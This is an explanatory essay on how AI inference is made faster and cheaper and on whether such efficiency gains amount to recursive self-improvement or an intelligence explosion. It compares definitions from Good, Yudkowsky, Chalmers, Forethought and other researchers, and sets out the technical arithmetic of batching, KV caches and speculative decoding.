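# Faster AI Inference and the Intelligence Explosion

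## What inference is and why its speed matters to AI research

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a chatbot user's question or a corrected version of a file sent by a program. Training is the earlier, separate process that makes the model. The speed and price of inference determine how many people a given stock of chips can serve. Now that AI companies use their own models as programmers and research assistants, speed and price also determine how much research those chips can do, and part of that research goes into making inference cheaper still. Some economists and forecasters count such gains as part of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Others regard them as ordinary engineering, like the improvements made to most widely used software.

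### How a language model produces text

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Its input and output are tokens, which are small units of text, code or image data. A short word is often one token, and a long word is often several. Many business customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), a report on the finances of Claude's developer.

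In training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, which predicts each next token, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Inference runs the model with its finished weights, without changing them. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because adjusting the weights requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. But inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, and developers trained a typical model on around 10 trillion. Because each training token takes three times the compute, training a typical model took roughly as much compute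 as a year of OpenAI's inference.

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) gives the standard account, in which each new token goes back through the model to yield the next until a special token ends the sequence. To avoid redoing all its earlier work at every step, the system keeps intermediate results for the tokens so far in the KV cache (named for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result it holds) and adds to it as the text grows.

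Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits it. Decode is usually limited by memory because, as *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) explains, every step has to fetch the model's weights and the KV cache. Each step produces only one token per user, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Operators therefore serve many users in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of them.

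### Throughput, latency and cost per token

Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all its users. Latency is how long one user, or one AI agent, waits. Engineers usually split latency into the time to the first token and the average time for each token after that.

An imaginary server costs $18 an hour to run. With one user, it produces a token every 10 milliseconds, so the user gets 100 tokens a second and total throughput is also 100. That is 360,000 tokens an hour, at $50 per million. If the operator puts 50 users on the same server, each user's next token takes longer, say 20 milliseconds. Each user then gets only 50 tokens a second and waits 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer that used to take 10. But throughput rises to 2,500 tokens a second, or nine million an hour, and the cost falls to $2 per million.

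Real systems roughly follow this pattern, up to a point. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports measurements showing that as batches grew, throughput rose by less and less while each user's delay kept growing. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) derived a theoretical curve for this trade-off, which gives the fastest single stream of output available at each cost per token for a given model and chip. An operator can move along the curve by paying more for faster output or accepting slower output to save money. An engineering advance shifts the whole curve, so that the same speed costs less. Reports of "faster inference" do not always make clear which has happened.

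The difference between cheap and fast inference matters a good deal for research. A company with a thousand unrelated bugs to fix wants cheap tokens and can tolerate slow ones, because a thousand agents can work in parallel. A long chain of reasoning needs low latency, because each step depends on the one before and extra agents don't help.

### Inference, experiments and final training runs

AI companies use computing power, or "compute", for more than training models and serving customers. Before the final training run for a model it will release, a developer tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. This exploration takes most of the money spent on research and development compute, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu estimate that final training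 runs made up about 10 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, also Chinese, though each figure has a wide margin of error.

Three uses of compute need separate names. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the company's own staff. Experiment compute tests research ideas, and training compute goes into the final training runs. These categories overlap slightly. Some modern training has the model generate many attempts at a problem and then reinforces the good ones. Generating those attempts is inference, so running the model more efficiently also reduces the compute needed for that part of training.

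AI agents that do research run on inference compute. An agent is a trained model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more tokens. The agent uses inference to write every line of code and read every log file. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, and all of them needed chips to run on.

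Agents also use experiment compute when they test something. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that uses both inference and experiment compute. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, which takes inference compute, then runs and times it, which takes experiment compute. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Making Claude cheaper to run would lower the cost of the rewriting but not of the timed runs.

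Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds an economic model of AI research on this distinction. His equations use inference compute because it determines the supply of automated researchers. He acknowledges leaving out shortages of experiment and training compute, either of which could still hold research back however many agents a company can afford. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include inference, experiment and training compute as separate inputs and treat each as a possible bottleneck.

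Outsiders can see only part of how a company divides its compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2024 and a little under $2 billion on inference. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. That sum includes the tokens that Anthropic's own agents consume, but they are not broken out. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

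### The loop

Suppose one of these agents finds a more efficient way to run the model it is a copy of. It might rewrite a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If the model then needs a third of the chip time for the same output, the company can run three times as many agents on the same hardware, or in some cases run the same number faster. Some of them look for the next improvement, and if they find one, the number of agents can grow again.

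Tadepalli compares such efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. If inference becomes cheaper, a fixed budget buys more hours of this work, but where part of the cost comes from running experiments, the increase is smaller than the gain in inference efficiency.

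A similar feedback loop exists in hardware, where AI helps design better chips. It is slower because the chips have to be manufactured and installed, and Anthropic has bought computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. New software, by contrast, can go onto existing machines as soon as it passes its tests.

Faster inference speeds up AI research only to the extent that a company puts the savings back into research, which it doesn't have to do. Anthropic runs all its workloads on a single pool of compute, according to Tom's Hardware, and for years its customers have wanted more compute than it had. Freed chips can therefore go to paying users, experiments or more agents. Some of the benefit also goes to customers through lower prices. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model had cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a mix of better efficiency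 and a lower price.

People are still involved in AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and wrote in mid-2026 that the field had not yet built such a system.

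### Two kinds of explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very rapid and accelerating AI progress that produces AI far beyond human ability. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

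A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. Forethought, a research organisation, singles this case out because it could outpace both the construction of chip factories and any regulation based on counting chips.

A feedback loop alone falls well short of either of these. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies feed back into their own development in some way, and that AI has done so for a long time. An explosion requires returns large enough that progress keeps speeding up even as the easy improvements run out, and Good's argument omits that requirement.

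Cheaper inference is an awkward case for both definitions because it lowers the cost of running a model without changing what the model can do. Forethought distinguishes efficiency improvements, where a new system does about the same things with less computing power, from capability improvements, where it does things that earlier systems did badly or could not do. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement. The distinction is less clear in training, because a developer who can train more efficiently can use the savings to train a larger, more capable model. It is clearer for a change that only makes a finished model cheaper to run.

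Suppose a model finds a way to run itself at a third of the cost. Its abilities stay the same, but a company with 30,000 agents can now run 90,000 for the same money. Tadepalli doubts that numbers can always make up for ability. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Still, an AI has added 60,000 workers to the research staff. This raises the question of whether AI has improved itself.

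Answering this question first requires settling what the phrase should mean, since writers use it for quite different things. The next steps are to understand how engineers make inference cheaper, measure how large a reported gain is and where it came from, and find out how much of the work was done by the AI and how much by its human colleagues. Then we can ask whether the cheaper inference led to more or better research. If it did, the remaining questions are whether each round of gains is enough to bring about the next, how far the gains can go, how long a round takes, and what companies and governments should track or perhaps limit.

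## Deciding what it means for a speed-up to count

Two people can agree that a model wrote a kernel, that the kernel cut the cost of running the model by two-thirds, and that the company spent the savings on research, and still disagree about whether AI improved itself, usually because they define self-improvement differently. Some writers use the term only for machines that become more intelligent, and some only where no person took part. Others apply it to a long run of progress, so no single gain could qualify, whoever produced it.

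### Smarter machines and faster machines

I. J. Good's 1965 argument is about smarter machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine would design better machines than people can, and that these would leave human intelligence "far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. An AI that writes a faster kernel for itself fits this argument badly, because it may be worse than people at many other tasks and the new kernel leaves its intelligence unchanged.

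The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge also put intelligence first in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treating speed as its consequence. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to make progress much faster, and that progress to include creating still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale.

Another argument relies only on speed. AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made a version of it in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made another in 1996, which Hanson (1996) quoted and answered in a message to the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky started from the observation that computer power doubles every two years, and took this to mean two years of work by the researchers. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling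 takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) adds up to four years, after which computer power would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky pointed out that this doesn't require the researchers to become any smarter.

Hanson, now an economist, replied in two sentences that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years, meaning years as the sped-up researchers experience them. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, researchers whose speed also doubles each time still need two calendar years per doubling, so the doublings never come any faster. Manufacturing time also limits the acceleration. Suppose every round includes six months of building chips, which goes no faster however quickly the designers think. The rounds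 then last 2.5 years, 1.5 years, one year, nine months and so on, and never less than six months. Computer power would end up doubling about twice a year, which is very fast, but it would not reach infinity on any date.

Faster inference suits the speed argument better than faster chips do, because new software doesn't need a factory. But the speed-up has to reduce latency, because the argument depends on each researcher finishing a line of thought sooner. Higher throughput brings the next idea sooner only if the agents can divide up the work of finding it.

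The philosopher David Chalmers named the two processes in 2010, calling them a "speed explosion" and an "intelligence explosion". In his view, either could in principle happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other if they happened together. Yudkowsky's later interest was in intelligence. On his website, he writes that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of computing power that his 1996 argument relied on. In *New report*, which announced a technical paper on the intelligence explosion, he hoped for further work specifically on cognitive intelligence, as opposed to "technological acceleration".

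### What writers now mean by recursive self-improvement

Most of the current debate uses the term "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it in the 2000s, as an extension of Good's argument, and complain that people have used it inconsistently since.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement is that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology meets this definition. It is still useful for spotting a feedback loop early, while people are doing most of the work. But it includes weak loops as well as strong ones, so an AI that saved an engineer ten minutes on a kernel would qualify.

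Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used the company's much stricter definition in 2026, reserving the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A sensible reason for this is that as long as some step needs a person, that person's pace limits the whole process, and the person has a chance to stop it. The drawback is that research could speed up greatly before meeting the definition. If AI did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, projects would take a tenth of the time, but the laboratory still wouldn't qualify.

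Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from automatability. AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. People might keep their jobs for years afterwards, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. Since the definition includes cost, whether research is automatable depends partly on the cost of inference. If an AI can already do the research but costs five times as much as a person, and nearly all of that cost is inference, then making inference five times cheaper makes the research automatable without any change in what the AI can do.

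Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can by themselves keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This doesn't require full automation, since human researchers can still be at work as long as the company isn't adding more of them. Nor does full automation guarantee it, because progress at a fully automated laboratory can still slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as computer power does in Yudkowsky's series.

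Acceleration is a property of a stretch of progress, so nobody can identify it from a single kernel. It also depends little on who wrote the code, since a human engineer's kernel could belong to an accelerating stretch if the human team stayed the same size. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a change that only makes a finished model cheaper to run doesn't change algorithmic efficiency. It has the same effect as giving the company more inference compute, which the fuller version of their model includes as a separate input to research. Someone applying the test to inference therefore has to decide whether to count a better kernel as part of the progress being measured or as an increase in the inputs to research.

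Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion differently, as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. In their model, the number of AI researchers a company can run is *AK*/*c*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms, *K* is its inference compute and *c* is the compute that one researcher needs at the start. With *K* fixed, doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers, so explosive growth in *A* guarantees explosive growth in the number of AIs. In a footnote, they add that the AIs would also become explosively more intelligent if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithm quality) goes up. Without that assumption, an intelligence explosion by their definition could consist entirely of more copies of the same AI. That would hardly match Good's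 idea of an intelligence explosion, and it would not meet the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues, which refers to capabilities.

A newer proposal treats efficiency as part of intelligence. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Google DeepMind researcher Sunehag (2026) defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of information. A chess expert sees at once what a novice has to calculate, so the expert has a better grasp of the position. The novice may eventually succeed by "grind", which means succeeding through a lot of work. Sunehag then applies this idea to building better AI. A system achieves a positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helped to build needs less work to make another improvement of similar size, or makes a larger one with the same resources. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains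 continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

That seems more favorable to inference gains, but a lot depends on how one counts work. Suppose an agent needs 50 million tokens to find a certain improvement, at $30 per million, and the model then becomes three times cheaper to run. The next comparable improvement still takes 50 million tokens, but its cost drops from $1,500 to $500. Sunehag describes both tokens and money as practical stand-ins for work, whose relation to it depends on the implementation. A smarter model might need only 10 million tokens, which would count as a gain in either unit.

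Sunehag also distinguishes the work each improvement takes from how quickly improvements arrive. Progress can accelerate even if each comparable advance takes more work than the last, as long as the supply of work grows faster still. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) for September 2026, over five times the figure for the previous September. Much of the work now involves coding agents alongside human developers. A rise like that could speed up AI development without any recursive gain. Shifting work from people to machines also makes work per improvement harder to measure, because computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls.

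### Efficiency, capability and the separate loop for chips

In their paper on software intelligence explosions for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements from capability improvements. This distinction is less ambitious than any of the definitions above, and it helps with most of the disputes. The adaptation of GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT was a capability improvement. OpenAI altered the model so that it held informative conversations and put it behind a simple interface, and Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to measure how much progress that was. Efficiency improvements can at least be measured by the computing power needed to reach the same level of performance.

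Some changes fit both categories. Asking a model to "think step by step" makes it more useful by drawing out abilities it already had, and can also let it match a model that took several times as much compute to train. Eth and Davidson still think the categories are worth separating, and they suspect that capability has mattered more. Over the decade before they wrote, AI's growing economic importance came mostly from new abilities, and much less from reductions in the computing power that old abilities needed.

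Forethought treats cheaper inference as part of software. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, defines software as everything other than compute, including training algorithms, synthetic data and ways to use computing power when a model runs. They describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI writes better software, which produces better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design of chips and of the machines that make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

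Chip design is done on computers, like software development. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill agree that the design work is virtual, but they put it in a separate loop for practical reasons. A new design can't be used until a factory has adapted its processes and produced a stock of the new chips, which takes many months. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which they estimate takes about three months. They also expect AI to take over chip design later than software, because much of the skill is held by specialists who work outside AI companies and pass it on through apprenticeship, and because new hardware has to be tested physically. Building factories is even slower and takes years.

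Forethought distinguishes three types of explosion, depending on which loops drive it. Software alone might be enough to cause an explosion. If it isn't, software and chip technology together might produce an AI-technology explosion, or a full-stack explosion if chip production is added. A software explosion would concentrate power among those who already owned the chips and the algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where much of the supply chain is.

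Inference gains are among the quickest improvements in the software loop. Like fine-tuning (a short extra round of training for an existing model), they often don't require the three months that a new model takes. This speed is part of why they interest people who worry about a sudden intelligence explosion, but they don't change the model's abilities.

### Whether cheaper thinking amounts to better thinking

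Hanson's objection that computer power "does not equal smartness" still holds up. A chess novice sped up tenfold can calculate ten times as many moves and may play better, but still has to work out what an expert recognises at a glance. If a research problem depends on an idea the model cannot have, running the model faster will only make it get stuck sooner.

Adding more researchers has similar limits, as Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford shows for AI research. Bostrom had made a similar point in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he declined to call companies or the scientific community superintelligences, although they do things no individual could do. His reasons were that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.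 Sunehag adds that members of a group have to spend some of their effort on coordinating, and that this effort grows with organisation. A group may therefore outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their equation by raising research effort to a power of at most one. If the power were a half, tripling research effort would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

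Sourbut (2025) argues in *You Can't Skip Exploration* that even the world's best reasoner, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to do research to discover anything new. Sourbut divides research output into throughput (how many experiments people run), modelling efficiency (how much they learn from each one) and exploration quality (how well they choose them). Choosing well depends on "taste", a feel for which experiments will be informative. Researchers acquire taste mostly through experience in their own field, and it goes out of date as the field changes, which happens quickly in AI. A cheaper copy of a model starts with the same taste as the original.

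These are good reasons not to call a cheaper model more intelligent, but much weaker reasons to ignore inference gains. Research takes labour, and running models faster or running more of them increases the supply. Sunehag cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They proved that the three-dimensional equations, with a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. Each agent produced an average of 13 million tokens, or about 40 a second without a pause. At a third of that speed, the same work would have taken 11 days instead of less than four. The agents were not weak, so the example doesn't support the idea that a million poor models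 could replace a good one, but it does show that a large volume of inference can produce a first-rate result.

Sourbut's argument also leaves more room for speed than the title suggests. He warns against underestimating throughput, and notes that AI systems could think about each experiment in far more depth than people do and share everything they observe with their copies. A faster model may therefore choose better experiments, and more copies may develop research taste sooner. But thinking can't fully replace running experiments, which someone still has to fund.

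Cheaper inference can also improve ability more directly. The same trained model often does better on problems with many steps if it generates several lines of reasoning and combines them, or revises its answer after feedback, and cheaper tokens allow more of this. In Sunehag's terms, the model has a larger work budget but the same grasp. The developer cares about what a given sum will buy, and so may not mind the difference much.

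A company can also spend the savings on a bigger model. If inference becomes three times cheaper, a model that needs three times as much computation per token costs no more to run than the old one did. The company has to train that model first, but if it uses one pool of chips for everything, as Anthropic does, it can use the chips freed from inference for training. Suppose a company has 100 chips, with 60 running research agents and 40 training models. After a threefold gain, the same agents need only 20 chips, so the company can train on 80, twice as many as before. The efficiency gain can then produce a more capable model because the company chose to move chips to training. According to Eth and Davidson, companies respond to gains in training efficiency by both cutting their costs and building better models.

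How far this conversion goes depends on the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's footnote that more effective training compute keeps producing more intelligence. Someone who doubts this can reasonably expect an explosion in speed and efficiency but still think an explosion in intelligence from software alone is less likely. Software can make a model faster fairly easily, and it may be able to help the model learn more from each example. Experience of an unfamiliar field is harder to get on a computer, and some of it has to come from experiments in the physical world. The usual reply is that the AI at first needs experience only in AI research, and that a huge, cheap AI workforce could later work on building something smarter. This is unsettled, so it is safer to report a gain in inference as additional research labour and to wait for separate evidence that the models became more capable.

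### Five cases

Applying the definitions to particular events shows most clearly how they differ. Each event in the table happens once, at a company that uses its own models for research. "Open" means that the event could be part of the process in question, but one event isn't enough to tell.

| Test | A person writes a faster kernel | An AI writes the same kernel | An AI helps design a faster chip | A small model learns to imitate a large one | The company buys more chips |
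|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to its own improvement | No, unless the person used AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, the large model supplies the examples | No |
| Good: a machine designs a more intelligent machine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Speed argument: AI shortens its own next round of work | No, a person did it | Yes, if latency falls | Yes, once factories have made the chip | Yes, if the small model can do the work | No |
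| Favaro and Clark: full automation | No | Only if AI ran the whole process | No, AI only helped | Only if AI ran the whole process | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | Open | Open | No, if compute has to stay fixed | Open | No, an outside input grew |
| Sunehag: recursive gain | No, unless the "system" includes the engineer | A first step, if work means cost | A first step, if work means cost | Only if the small model can make comparable improvements | No, the work budget grew |
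| Forethought: type of software improvement | Efficiency | Efficiency | Neither, it is hardware | Efficiency | Neither, it is hardware |
| Forethought: feedback loop | None, a person did it | Software | Chip technology | Software | None |

No event in the table passes Good's test, but each one lets the company run more AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling *A* with a better kernel has the same immediate effect on the number of copies as doubling *K* with a purchase. But someone has to pay for each further doubling of *K*, while better algorithms can in principle lead to still better algorithms without more chips.

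Even that contrast is not entirely firm. If the company bought the chips with money its models earned, AI contributed to the purchase, and Cunningham and colleagues have a version of their model in which higher economic output finances more computing power. Whether new chips are an outside input therefore depends on how large a system one considers. Kernels and chips are also hard to separate in practice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy takes a great deal of optimisation as they get faster and as companies link more of them together. A company that uses the same percentage of its chips' peak speed this year as last year will appear to have made no algorithmic progress, only to have bought more compute, even though it may have taken much clever work on kernels to maintain that percentage.

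Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, is the easiest speed-up to overrate. It often produces a large saving, and an AI plainly contributed to it. But the small model gets its abilities from the large one, so a company that distils the copy, and then the copy of the copy, will soon run out of gains. It then needs a better large model. Distillation can help with that indirectly if the small model is good enough to work as a cheap research assistant, so its entry under recursive gain depends on what the small model can still do.

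The two kernels are the most instructive pair because they could differ only in who wrote them. The code, the savings and the number of extra agents could all be the same. Authorship matters because it affects how quickly the next kernel can be written. If only people can write kernels, tripling the number of agents doesn't speed up that work, and the company has to hire more engineers. If agents can write them, the company now has three times as many potential authors. An AI-written kernel is therefore better evidence of a working feedback loop than a human-written one, even though it runs no faster. The evidence becomes much stronger if the extra agents then find another gain of similar size with no more human help than the first time.

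## How inference is made faster and cheaper

A chip running a language model has to fetch numbers from its memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two. Engineers make inference cheaper largely by finding out which job is slower, then doing less of it or sharing it among more users. Which job is slower depends on the length of the prompt, the number of users and the design of the model, so a method that doubles the speed in one setting may not help in another.

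### One model on one chip

Erdil starts from the simplest case, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) on a single chip, with short prompts. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If *b* users share a batch, one decode step takes whichever of these is longer:

- reading the weights: (bytes per weight × number of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth
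- arithmetic: (2 × number of weights × *b*) ÷ operations per second

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data memory can deliver each second. A chip with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 2 quadrillion operations per second might run a model with 20 billion weights of one byte each. Every decode step has to read all 20 gigabytes, which takes 5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is 40 billion operations, which take 20 microseconds. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could produce 50,000 tokens a second. With one user, the arithmetic units are busy for 0.4 per cent of the time.

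The gap is a factor of 250, so roughly 250 users can share each reading of the weights before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each user still gets 200 tokens a second. Erdil assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the cost per million tokens drops from $2.78 with one user to about one cent with 250. Adding users beyond 250 slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token. With 500, each step takes 10 milliseconds instead of 5.

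The best batch size depends only on the bytes per weight and the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. For a model ten times as large, it would still be 250, though each user would get 20 tokens a second.

During prefill, the model processes all the tokens in a prompt together. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it needs only one 5-millisecond reading of the weights, and the arithmetic takes 0.2 seconds. Writing 10,000 tokens for a single user would take 50 seconds. Erdil estimates that in real systems, decode at practical speeds uses a third to a fifth as much of the chip's arithmetic capacity as prefill does. This is a good reason for input tokens to cost less than output tokens, and he found that OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o roughly matched the lower figure.

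### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the KV cache. Suppose it takes up 100 kilobytes per token and every user has 10,000 tokens of text. Each user's cache is then one gigabyte, and the chip has to read it for each new token. Users share the weights but not their caches, so 250 users add 250 gigabytes of reading, which adds 62.5 milliseconds to a step that took 5 milliseconds. Total output falls from 50,000 tokens a second to about 3,700. The caches wouldn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory anyway.

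Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, it must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and larger batches don't reduce that figure. This matters for AI agents, which often build up long contexts as they work.

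The example also leaves out communication between chips. Large models have to be split across several chips, which each compute part of every matrix multiplication and then combine their results. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with four multiplications that have to happen in sequence, so each token takes 320 of these rounds. Erdil estimates that with Nvidia's standard software, each round has a fixed delay of about 4 microseconds to start a kernel and 6.8 to combine the results. These delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit a single user to under 290 tokens a second even if memory reads and arithmetic took no time.

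Chips also fall short of their advertised speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75 per cent of its rated bandwidth and 70 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed. At that bandwidth, the imaginary user would get 150 tokens a second instead of 200.

### Methods that leave the output unchanged

Some methods do the same calculation with less waste. They may add numbers in a different order, which can cause tiny rounding differences, but the model's abilities stay the same.

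Fused kernels combine several operations so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back. FlashAttention is the best-known example. Attention is the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. For a 10,000-token prompt, a simple program would write a table of 100 million scores to memory, read it back to normalise it, and read it again to use it. It would do this many times in every layer. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles that fit in fast on-chip memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. In the example, this reduces the extra memory traffic in prefill but doesn't shorten the 5 milliseconds spent reading weights. Fusing also saves a few microseconds for each kernel that no longer has to be started.

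The gain from this approach depends on how much time the model spends on small operations instead of large matrix multiplications. In a discussion of his article *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt cited a case where small operations took 40 per cent of the running time. Removing all of them would have made that model about 1.7 times as fast. The main drawback is that a kernel written for one chip and one model design often has to be rewritten for the next.

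Batching raises throughput in the example from 200 to 50,000 tokens a second, but only if the batch stays full. If an operator starts 250 requests together and waits for the longest answer to finish, and the average answer is a tenth as long as the longest, the average slot in the batch is empty 90 per cent of the time. Continuous batching gives each slot to a new request as soon as the old one finishes.

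The batch also has to fit in memory. PagedAttention stores the KV cache in small blocks, so the system doesn't need to reserve space for the longest answer a user might receive. RadixAttention lets requests that begin with the same text share the cache for that text. This suits agents, because they often start from identical instructions and resend their whole history with every new command. According to Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, these methods need tables to track the blocks, rules for deleting old blocks and coordination between machines.

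The 10,000-token prompt takes 0.2 seconds of arithmetic, as long as 40 decode steps. If the same chip handles both prefill and decode, everyone else's answers can freeze during that time. Operators can avoid this by putting prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. They then have to send the cache across the network, which takes about 20 milliseconds for one gigabyte on a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. They also have to guess how many chips each group needs, and a day of long prompts and short answers leaves the decode chips idle.

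Speculative decoding avoids running a large model once for every token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. Erdil describes how the system decides which tokens to keep. It accepts a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small model did.

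This gives the same distribution of answers as the large model working alone. Suppose the small model gives the word "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.4. The system accepts a drafted "cat" four times out of five, so the probability that "cat" is drafted and accepted is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. When the small model gives a word a lower probability than the large model does, the replacement step makes up the difference.

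If the system drafts γ tokens at a time and accepts each with probability α, a round yields (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens on average. With α at 0.8 and five tokens per draft, the average is 3.36 tokens. On the imaginary chip, a draft model with one billion weights takes 0.25 milliseconds per token, so each round takes 1.25 milliseconds to draft and 5 milliseconds to check. This raises a single user's speed from 200 tokens a second to about 540.

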